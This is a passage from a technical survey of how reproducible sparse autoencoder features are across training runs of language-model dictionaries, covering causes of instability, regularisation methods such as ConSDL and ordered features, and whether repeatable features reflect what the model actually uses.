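Each feature in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, so the best cosine similarity is 0.5 and no feature matches at a threshold of 0.7. By the usual measure, the dictionaries share no features, although they span the same plane. A is sparser on some activations and B on others. If activations are spread evenly around the circle, both have the same average number of active features and average sum of strengths, because B is A rotated by 60 degrees.

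Features that are ambiguous in this way can still have a high reappearance rate. If each run landed at a random angle, the nearest directions of two runs would be less than 46 degrees apart, and so would match, about 76 per cent of the time. All three features would then have a rate of about 0.76, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them from other directions.

The example assumes ideal codes, which an ordinary encoder cannot always compute. Cui and colleagues use three directions at the same angles and mix them with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the three directions sum to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation. No method could therefore recover the original strengths from the activation alone. An autoencoder whose encoder rows equal its decoder directions does even worse, returning 0.3, 0 and 0.

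### What stable and unstable features look like

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stable features of their GPT-2 dictionaries, which returned in nearly every run, with the unstable ones, which returned in almost none. Stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Unstable features still have many training examples, since 0.18 per cent of 1 billion training tokens is 1.8 million.

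The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1 per cent of the unstable group and 32.0 per cent of the stable group. A typical unstable feature responds to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified another 100 with 88 per cent accuracy. These counts exclude features with poor descriptions.

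To measure how much the features contribute, the researchers set some of their strengths to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. At the average rates this slightly over-corrects, since four unstable features are active on 0.72 per cent of tokens in total, slightly more than one stable feature. Even so, removing unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it much more. When these reconstructions replaced the real activations in the model, its next-word predictions also worsened much more after the removal of stable features. A typical unstable feature by itself therefore contributes little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

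The decoder directions suggest why unstable features fail to return. Individual directions change from run to run, but the region they occupy largely stays the same. The main subspace of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that other run's own main subspace did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions also worked about as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on. Unstable features also spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones, as measured by effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of directions uses but gives less weight to those it barely uses. In sets of equal size, the effective rank of unstable features was 0.59 to 0.65 times the 768 available dimensions, depending on the cut-off, compared with about 0.80 times for stable features.

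That region is large, however. Its effective rank of 0.59 corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would also capture 59 per cent of the squared length of an average direction. The result supports the idea that unstable features share a region, but it does not locate small planes like the one in the example.

Gerasimov and colleagues therefore built synthetic data that they knew contained the small plane. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane, and made each activation by adding up 8 of them. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

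Rotation inside the plane cannot fully explain the instability even here. If another run had 20 directions scattered around the same plane, almost any direction in it would have a neighbour within 45 degrees and count as returned. The return rate was 0.25, so many learned directions probably pointed partly out of the plane, mixing its features with others. The researchers offer the synthetic model as one mechanism that can cause instability on its own, and do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

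Instability also varies by layer. In a set of GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 features, 21.9 per cent of features were unstable at layer 4, 8.0 per cent at layer 7 and 3.1 per cent at layer 10. Width alone evidently does not determine the share of unstable features, since a dictionary four times as wide had a lower share at layer 4 of GPT-2 (8.8 per cent) but a higher one at layer 7 of Pythia 160M (46.8 per cent, up from 6.2).

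### Crowded features return more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that crowded features, whose directions share a small region with many others, were more stable than uncrowded ones. They had expected the opposite, as one would if ambiguity arises where many directions lie close together. They trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 features on a middle layer of Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none.

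They then tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run, using six statistics: how often the feature is active, how strong it is when active, how much it contributes to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and its crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

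| Active features per token (k) | Features active often enough to assess | Stable features | AUROC, all six statistics | AUROC, frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

These figures are for 1 billion training tokens and one of the three seeds. Averaged over all three seeds, the six statistics together score 0.869 at k = 64, while frequency alone scores 0.610. Crowding alone scores 0.816, and dropping frequency from the six does not lower the score. Rarity alone therefore poorly explains why features fail to return.

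Dead features partly explain the collapse at k = 256, since 69 per cent of that dictionary was never active. But only about 16 per cent of the remaining features were stable. With half as many active features as dimensions, the sparsity rule is a weak constraint, and we would expect many different solutions given the arguments about rotation.

Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded features match more often merely because they sit in busy parts of the space, where any direction is likely to have a neighbour. They randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowded and empty regions but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance (0.501). They also correlated the strengths of matched features across runs. The median correlation was 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest among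 the most crowded features. In these dictionaries, a match at 0.7 usually finds the same feature, at least in the sense that the two are active on the same tokens.

Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against explaining their matches by a shared subspace. It counts against the idea that crowded features return by matching whatever direction lies nearby, but it leaves open whether unstable features come from mixing within a subspace, because the correlations cover only matched features. The two studies are compatible, since the unstable features could share a region of several hundred dimensions without having close neighbours in it. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that training represents in every run, but they have not tested this.

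The AUROC figures make the prediction look somewhat easier than it is because they leave out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are the hard cases. Two comparisons are also too few to show that a feature returns reliably. However, a separate test with five seeds gave slightly better predictions, so the result does not seem to come from using so few runs. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M also scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, close to the 0.852 scored by a predictor fitted on Pythia 160M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

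### One direction that dominates the variance

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these activations concentrate between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models. This direction is easy to find, yet the features that reconstruct it differ from one training run to the next.

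A dictionary can represent the dominant direction v with one feature that points along v, or with two features that lean away from v by the same angle θ on opposite sides. When both are active at equal strength, their sideways parts cancel and only v remains. The two features may lean left and right in one training run, and up and down in another. At θ = 45°, each feature from one run has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each feature from the other, which is too low to match, although both pairs rebuild v perfectly. TopK does not favour either pair or the single feature, as long as its limit on active features leaves room for two. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because a pair needs a total strength 1/cos θ times as large, or 1.41 times at 45°.

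The cancellation also distorts measures of importance. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model's predictions get when they set one feature's strength to zero. Removing one feature of a cancelling pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. At θ = 75°, the resulting squared error is 3.7 times the error from removing both. A feature can therefore rank near the top because of how the dictionary split v, even if its own direction means little.

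Delisle and Tan ranked features this way and counted how many of the top 50 had a match in another run. Then they removed the component along v from the activations, trained new dictionaries on what was left, and added the component back to the reconstructions.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top 50 that return, standard | Top 50 that return, direction removed | Whole dictionary, standard | Whole dictionary, direction removed |
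|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Removing the direction greatly changes the top of the ranking but changes the rest of the dictionary much less. The features that together reconstruct v make up only about 1 per cent of those in use. Massive activations therefore explain why the features that appear most important are so unstable, but they do not explain most of the instability in the dictionary.

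The ranking looks worse on some tests than on others. When the researchers replaced a GPT-2 feature's strength with another positive value it often takes, instead of zero, 83 per cent of the top 50 features returned even with v left in. In the same test on Pythia 1.4B, only 27.5 per cent returned.

The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. If it holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. The Qwen dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside v. The dominant direction affects crosscoders as well. On four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, 3 to 4 per cent of the top 50 crosscoder features returned under another seed, compared with 83 to 93 per cent after the researchers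 removed the dominant direction from both inputs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features matter most, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they masked random samples of features, which contain few of those that rebuild v. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries. The data probably differed as well. A dictionary that rebuilds a direction holding 97 per cent of the variance scores at least 0.97, but the main GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues scored 0.892. That direction was presumably much weaker in their activations, perhaps because of how they prepared them.

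### Splitting and absorption

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. For instance, a small dictionary has one feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits), while a larger one has separate features for the digits and the letters. Feature absorption happens within one dictionary. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over its contribution.

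Both can follow from the training objective. Suppose a model represents any dog as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a labrador, so that a labrador is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each part needs two active features on a labrador, with a total strength of 2. If the labrador feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone reconstructs the activation with a strength of 1.41. This lowers an L1 penalty, and under TopK it frees a place for another feature. The dog feature is now active on every dog except labradors, which could easily mislead someone into thinking the model does not class labradors as dogs.

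Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves a general version for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. A feature that is active only when another feature is active cannot belong to an optimal dictionary, unless the two point the same way. The absence of a hierarchy among a dictionary's features is therefore not evidence that the model lacks one. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations on the kind of text the dictionary was trained on, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The theory assumes ideal codes and does not cover TopK, though the labrador example suggests a similar pressure there.

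Absorption can also cause a matching rule to pair a feature with the wrong concept. Suppose the general dog part is twice as strong as the part specific to labradors. The absorbed labrador feature then points along (0.89, 0.45). If another run keeps the two parts separate, this feature has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that run's dog feature and 0.45 with its labrador feature. At a threshold of 0.7, the labrador feature counts as returned because it matches the dog feature.

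Splitting has no natural stopping point. If two features with different directions are both used to rebuild an activation, a single feature pointing straight at that activation would rebuild it with less total strength. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, one optimal solution gives every data point its own feature, although points on the same ray from the dictionary's constant vector can share one.

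Concepts that occupy several dimensions are especially likely to split. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies a concept that fills part of an m-dimensional subspace when only k < m features may be active on it. To reconstruct the concept within error ε, the dictionary needs a number of directions that grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((m − k)/k). For a ring in a plane with one active feature, halving the error takes roughly twice as many directions. In the language model Mistral 7B, the months of the year form such a ring, and the researchers selected 77 SAE features that respond to month names. They also found a smooth curve for age. A smooth curve has no fixed boundary between one feature's range and the next, so two runs can divide it differently without either being wrong.

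Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, they showed that features vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries. A canonical unit would appear in every adequate dictionary, so a broad feature that disappears from larger dictionaries is not canonical. The argument is strong against treating any one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts, but weaker against particular features, because most of those that Peng and colleagues followed on text embeddings had a match in every larger dictionary.

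### Noise or real ambiguity

Noise should shrink as training improves, and some of the instability does. In the Pythia 70M experiments of Lim and colleagues, 15 per cent of the features with a clear label were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after 1 billion. Dead features also count as noise, because a feature that is never active provides no information about the model. But on GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off well above zero as the training data grew, and the remaining instability is hard to attribute to noise that more data would remove.

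If runs disagree because many dictionaries fit equally well, adding a small rule that favours one of them should make the runs agree with almost no loss of accuracy. Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 features that returned rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active features and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the runs had disagreed over v because the alternatives fit almost equally well.

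For the whole dictionary, the same penalty raised the share from 45.8 to 57.3 per cent, so it removed only part of the disagreement between runs. A stronger penalty on Pythia 1.4B raised the share from 62.5 to 79.4 per cent and increased the error outside v by about 3 per cent. Raising the share above 90 per cent more than doubled that error and left only 8 active features per token. Some features differ between runs because the choice makes almost no difference to the loss, while others can be made to agree only by making the reconstruction much worse.

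Training may not be able to move freely between solutions with nearly equal loss. Delisle and Tan restarted only the features most aligned with v, 40 times across eight models, and never came within 1 per cent of the original error with the same amount of training. The rest of the dictionary had probably adapted to the particular features it was trained with. A run can therefore get stuck in one of many good solutions, so its result depends on both the ambiguity and the random start.

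An autoencoder can also miss feature directions that could be recovered from the data. In the synthetic experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 20 features in the plane had definite true directions that the dictionaries failed to find. The researchers took activations with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted what the other features explained, and grouped the remainders into clusters. The cluster centres lay much closer to the true directions than the dictionary features did, although the method required knowing the number of true features. A smooth curve or an evenly filled plane, by contrast, has no true directions to recover, so another run can be expected to reproduce at most the subspace.

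## Training dictionaries that repeat, and what repetition proves

When many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, a researcher can make training runs agree by adding a rule that fewer of those dictionaries satisfy. The rules tried so far range from a one-line penalty to a new way of computing feature strengths, and most make at least some features more repeatable. The usefulness of this repeatability depends on whether the rule leads training to directions the model uses, or only to the same directions every time.

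### Penalising the weights

The simplest rule is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds the term λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²) to the loss. It also fixes every decoder direction at length 1, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty only shrinks encoder rows. If a feature contributes little to the reconstruction, the penalty shrinks its encoder row until the feature stops working.

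They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M and compared three seeds, using a joint encoder and decoder rule with a threshold of 0.7. The penalty raised the share of live features that returned from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but it also killed about 90 per cent of the dictionary. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 live features remained, and 35 per cent of those is about 600. Two per cent of the original 16,384 is about 330, so the number of repeatable features grew far less than their share did.

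The baseline was also unusually poor. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, under nearly the same rule and with a dictionary twice as wide. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they have not run that comparison.

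They tested whether the surviving features were better for steering, which means adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model judged whether the text had changed in a way related to the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3 per cent for the ordinary dictionary and 13.0 per cent for the penalised one, but only features with a valid description were counted. Of the 300 features sampled from each dictionary, all of the ordinary ones had a valid description, while 115 of the penalised ones did not. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the penalised dictionary's rate to 8.0 per cent.

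### Ordering the features or anchoring them to data

A Matryoshka SAE trains a small group of features to reconstruct activations alone, then a larger group that contains the first, and so on. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extended this to groups of every length. Their loss is

L = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖h − ĥ_ℓ‖²,

where ĥ_ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ features only and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Feature 1 contributes to every term and the last feature to only one, so training puts the most useful features first.

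The loss may limit how features mix. A linear autoencoder can rotate its features among themselves without changing the full reconstruction, but a rotation changes what the first feature can reconstruct alone, and the loss depends on that too. For perpendicular directions, Rippel and colleagues proved in 2014 that this kind of loss has a single solution, the principal components in order of variance. The loss also numbers features consistently, but this doesn't help anyone who already matches them by similarity.

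On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, the early features of the ordered dictionaries were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka dictionaries. Compared with the Matryoshka version with randomly chosen groups, the ordered version lost its advantage somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and it was less repeatable across the whole dictionary. On Pythia 70M, the advantage ended after about 128 features. The ordered dictionaries also reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took more computation to train.

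Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, the method clusters the activations and builds the directions from the cluster centres. This rules out directions far from any data, and different runs should find similar centres. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, could not get results steady enough to include the method in their comparison on two vision models and two language models.

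### Two-sided features and better conditioning

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes three changes to a TopK dictionary, each aimed at a different cause of instability.

Their first change lets strengths be negative. An ordinary dictionary often uses two features for one line, one for each direction, like the opposite pairs in the toy models. The new rule keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one feature can represent both directions. A strength of zero then no longer clearly means that a concept is absent.

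The second change improves the dictionary's conditioning, by penalising features that point in similar directions and compete for the same activation. For each activation, the method takes the set S of the 2k features with the largest scores and adds a penalty proportional to

R = (1/|S|) Σ_{i≠j} cos²(e_i, e_j).

Two perpendicular features give R = 0, and two features 60 degrees apart give R = 0.25. The closer the directions in S are to perpendicular, the harder it is to rebuild the activation from a different set of them.

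The third is a multistep encoder. In a single pass, a feature can score highly just because it overlaps with an active one. The multistep encoder feeds its first selection back in, corrects the scores and selects again, five times in all.

On Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active per token, ordinary TopK dictionaries had an average matched similarity of 0.813. Two-sided features raised it to 0.873. Adding the conditioning penalty lowered it to 0.858, and then adding the multistep encoder lowered it to 0.797, below ordinary TopK. The order was the same on DINOv2, a vision model. But on synthetic data with randomly placed features, all three changes together reached 0.999. Because the multistep version also had the lowest reconstruction error, Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck on real activations.

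They also measured whether matched features were active on the same tokens. In two ordinary TopK runs on Pythia, the overlap corresponded to about 23 of the 40 active features having their counterpart active in the other run. Two-sided features raised this to about 31, and the conditioning penalty lowered it to about 28. Even if a dictionary repeated perfectly, its features' strengths might not, since Nelson and colleagues prove that with some dictionaries two different encoders can reconstruct equally well.

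### Sparse coding in place of an encoder

An SAE's encoder estimates the feature strengths in one step. Before SAEs, researchers used sparse coding, which computes the strengths by solving an optimisation problem for each input. Choi and colleagues returned to sparse coding because they suspected that the encoder's poor estimates cause different training runs to arrive at different decoder directions.

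A test on synthetic data supports the first half of that idea. In an L1 dictionary with 3,072 features, the decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but the encoder's strengths correlated at only 0.83 with the true strengths. Keeping the directions and solving for the strengths raised the correlation to 0.975.

Each training step of their method, ConSDL, has three parts:

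1. For each activation, an iterative solver finds the non-negative strengths that minimise ½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i under the current dictionary.
2. The method keeps the features that the solver selected and recomputes their strengths without the penalty. In the hand-worked example from the first section, this would turn the shrunken strengths 2.5 and 1.5 back into 3 and 2.
3. It updates the decoder directions, with an extra penalty on pairs that are active together and point in very similar directions.

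The second part, recomputing the strengths, was essential. In a Pythia 160M dictionary with 12,288 features, solving for the strengths without recomputing them left 9,767 features dead, and the average similarity between runs was 0.29. Recomputing them raised the similarity to 0.84 and left no dead features.

The third part of ConSDL prevents duplicates, which can make a dictionary look more repeatable than it is. If every run learns five copies of an easy direction, one-to-one matching counts five successes. On the vision model CLIP, ConSDL without the third part had about 5,600 duplicates among 12,288 features and an average similarity of 0.85. Removing near-copies lowered the average similarity to 0.78, the same as for the full method, which had almost no duplicates.

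Across four models, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, ConSDL averaged a similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for TopK. The next-best method, MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, averaged 0.82, but about a quarter of its features were dead or duplicated. ConSDL's lead was larger for strengths, with an average correlation between matched features of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for TopK, the next-best method on that measure.

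The small lead in similarity may be partly due to tuning. For ConSDL and the L1 dictionaries, Choi and colleagues chose the penalty setting that gave the highest product of similarity and usable features, while the target sparsity determined TopK's setting. ConSDL is also slow. With 12,288 features on Pythia, it took 10 times as long as TopK to train per token and 22 times as long to compute strengths afterwards.

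### Pooling features from several runs

A researcher can also train several dictionaries and keep only the features that reappear across them, instead of making every dictionary repeatable. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.95 for the reappearance rate would keep about 8,500 of 16,384 features. This needs no new training method, but it multiplies the training compute by the number of runs and discards the other features' contribution to the reconstruction. The measured rates of the chosen features will also be somewhat too high, because selection favours features that reappeared often by chance. Measuring their rates again on new runs would give a fair estimate.

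Two related methods select features during training. According to Jedryszek and Crook, Marks and colleagues trained several SAEs in parallel in 2024 and rewarded them for learning similar features. In 2025, Martin-Linares and Ling trained dictionaries one after another. After each round, they kept the features that contributed most to next-word prediction and froze their encoder rows for the next round. Of about 65,000 features, 197 survived every round. Because the method carries features forward, their survival shows that they stayed useful, but not that a fresh run would find them.

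### How the gains compare

| Change | Model | Features | Matching rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Pythia 70M | 16,384, about 1,700 live with the penalty | one-to-one, encoder and decoder, threshold 0.7 | under 2% of live features | about 35% |
| Ordered features | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | one-to-one, decoder, average similarity | Matryoshka SAE | higher for early features, lower overall |
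| Two-sided features | Pythia 160M | 4,096 | one-to-one, decoder, average similarity ignoring sign | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Two-sided features and conditioning | Pythia 160M | 4,096 | same | 0.813 | 0.858 |
| Two-sided features, conditioning and multistep encoder | Pythia 160M | 4,096 | same | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Two-sided features and conditioning | average of four models | 3,072 to 12,288 | one-to-one, decoder, average similarity | 0.73 | 0.77 |
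| Sparse coding (ConSDL) | average of four models | 3,072 to 12,288 | same | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The last two rows come from the same experiments and are the only ones that allow a direct comparison between methods. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.53 in those experiments, the lowest of all seven methods, so the ordered features' advantage over them on early features is a modest achievement.

Among the new methods for getting more repeatable features, two-sided features are probably the best to try first, because they add almost no computation. An ordinary L1 dictionary is also a strong candidate. On GPT-2 it was much more repeatable than TopK, though its reconstructions were less accurate. ConSDL is suitable when the feature strengths themselves must be repeatable and training can use ten times as much computation. None of these methods has been shown to work at the scale of the largest language models,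 and Choi and colleagues tested only models with 768-dimensional activations.

### Whether repeatable features are the true ones

Researchers can directly check whether a dictionary has recovered the true features only on synthetic data, where they know which features produced the activations. Choi and colleagues created 16 synthetic datasets that varied in the number of true features and in how much those features differed in frequency. Across methods and datasets, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true feature directions and 0.99 for feature strengths. On these datasets, methods whose runs agreed more usually also recovered the true features more accurately.

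Reconstruction is a much worse guide than repetition to whether a dictionary has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in a synthetic setting despite good reconstruction. How well dictionaries recover the true features depends heavily on the setting. In Choi and colleagues' data, with all features equally common, TopK dictionaries had an average similarity to the true features of 0.98 when there were 3,072 of them and 0.18 when there were 12,288. A similarity of 0.18 is not far above what the best of 12,288 random directions would reach by chance, yet the dictionary still explained 40 per cent of the variance.

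Different training runs can also make the same errors. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 true features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Ordinary dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the true features. Ordered dictionaries had a similarity of 0.66 to one another and 0.81 to the true features. If the runs' errors were unrelated, their similarity to one another would be about the square of their similarity to the true features. That would be 0.66 for the ordered dictionaries, which matches the result, but only 0.23 for the ordinary ones, which suggests that the ordinary runs shared some of their errors. Agreement between runs was higher for the better method, but it made the ordinary dictionaries look more accurate than they were.

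These synthetic datasets were all built by adding separate features together, but it is disputed whether real activations have that structure. ConSDL recovered the synthetic features almost perfectly, but its runs agreed less on real activations. Choi and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including that some concepts may not correspond to single directions.

Repetition passes two controls that descriptions and common benchmarks fail. When dictionaries are trained on an untrained GPT-2, few of their features return under another seed. Two dictionaries whose directions barely move from independent random starting points would also match only at chance level. A feature that keeps returning is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the dictionary's starting weights, and the training procedure alone does not explain it.

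### Features that return without doing what their label suggests

None of this shows that the model uses the feature. An audit of SAE features found some with near-perfect geometric matches that never activated when their concept was present. This can happen because the encoder row and bias determine when a feature is active, while most matching rules compare only decoder directions. Suppose two features have the decoder direction (1, 0), and one of them has an encoder bias of −10. Their cosine similarity is 1, but on the activation (3, 2) the feature with that bias has a score of 3 − 10 = −7, so it stays off and removing it has no effect on such inputs.

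Correlating the strengths of matched features would expose this pair if the other feature worked normally, but not if both runs had learned the same fault. To detect a shared fault, a researcher has to check that the feature is active on examples known to contain the concept.

Other repeatable features are real parts of the model but are uninformative. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input. In one study of transcoders, most features shared across seeds were single neurons of the block. The model computes with neurons, so in this case we can correctly infer that it uses the features that repeat. But we can read neurons off the model's weights without training a dictionary, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Before treating a repeatable feature from a feedforward block as a discovery, it is worth comparing its decoder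 direction with the output weights of individual neurons.

The removal experiments on GPT-2 provide general evidence that stable features matter, but they tested groups of features. This evidence makes a stable feature a better candidate for intervention than an unstable one. Researchers still need to intervene on a particular feature to test whether the model uses it, and for what.

### Stability from an arbitrary choice

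A method can make features repeatable by imposing a choice that has nothing to do with the model, most crudely by fixing the seed. Wang and colleagues trained ordered dictionaries on Pythia 70M with the same seed but two different text collections, and the average similarity reached 0.8. They suspect that the later features barely changed during training. If so, those features matched because they started in the same place, and the score would be weak evidence about Pythia.

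Principal component analysis shows that a choice of directions can be arbitrary even when it depends on the data. Suppose a model represents two equally common concepts as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each token contains exactly one of them at strength 1. The principal components, computed without subtracting the mean, point along the sum and the difference of these two directions. Every run on these activations gives the same two components, so both have a reappearance rate of 1. The absolute cosine similarity with each concept is 0.89 for the first component and 0.45 for the second. Neither component is a concept, although the first would pass a match threshold of 0.7 for both concepts.

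A milder case is the L1 penalty that Delisle and Tan used to settle how a dictionary splits up the dominant direction. The penalty favours a single feature over a cancelling pair. That is still the researcher's choice, though a sensible one because a single feature is easier to interpret.

Dictionary size also affects which features appear. On CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 features has one for golden retrievers. At 12,288 features, six features replace it, covering things like fur, tails and puppies, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. An L1 dictionary keeps almost the same retriever feature at both sizes, with a similarity of 0.99. Across the four models, 45 to 55 per cent of ConSDL's repeatable features at the smaller size had two or more counterparts at the larger size, compared with 12 to 37 per cent for L1. So ConSDL, which repeats best across seeds, changes more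 than L1 when the dictionary grows.

Varying such a choice shows how much of the stability comes from it. A researcher can change the weights p(ℓ) for ordered features, or recompute an archetypal SAE's cluster centres from other text. Features that survive the change depend less on the rule. Even for features that don't survive, a fixed rule can be useful because it lets two laboratories get the same dictionary from the same model. It helps less when the models differ. If two solutions are nearly tied, a slight difference in the activations can make the same rule yield a different one for each model, and each dictionary will then contain perfectly repeatable features that the other lacks.

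## Rotating the coordinates of one model's activations

Rotating a model's activations is a mild way to change them, because it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on a layer's activations and another on the same activations multiplied by an orthogonal matrix Q. Multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ recovers the originals exactly. Both sets come from the same model, so any feature that appears in only one dictionary is a product of the training method.

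### The same loss in any coordinates

To turn a dictionary for the original activations into one for the rotated activations, replace W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec with Q W_dec and b_dec with Q b_dec, and keep b_enc. The scores on a rotated activation are then

W_enc Qᵀ(Qh) + b_enc = W_enc h + b_enc,

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The L1, TopK and BatchTopK rules depend only on the scores, so the strengths z are the same as before. The copy becomes

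Q W_dec z + Q b_dec = Qĥ,

and since a rotation preserves lengths, ‖Qh − Qĥ‖² = ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty on the strengths doesn't change either. The same holds for the penalty in *Aligned Training* (2026), which multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction. Every dictionary for h therefore has a counterpart for Qh with exactly the same loss, and vice versa. (Q W_dec turns all the features together, whereas the rotation that Gupte and colleagues used mixes them with one another.)

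The first section's dictionary, with its right, up, left and down features, can serve as a check under the L1 rule. Let Q be the rotation by about 53 degrees that sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 2) | (0.2, 3.6) |
| Direction of the right feature | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Direction of the up feature | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
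| Strengths of right and up | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Copy | (2.5, 1.5) | (0.3, 2.9) |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Matching these dictionaries without undoing the rotation would pair all four features with the wrong partners at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. For example, the rotated right feature has a similarity of 0.6 with the original right feature and 0.8 with the original up feature. In 768 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost no accidental matches at 0.7, so the same mistake would make nearly every feature look exclusive to one model.

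Equal losses don't guarantee that training arrives at corresponding dictionaries. Plain gradient descent does, provided the researcher rotates the starting weights too. If g is the gradient of the original loss at a decoder direction e, then the gradient of the new loss at Qe is Qg, and a step with learning rate η gives

Qe − ηQg = Q(e − ηg).

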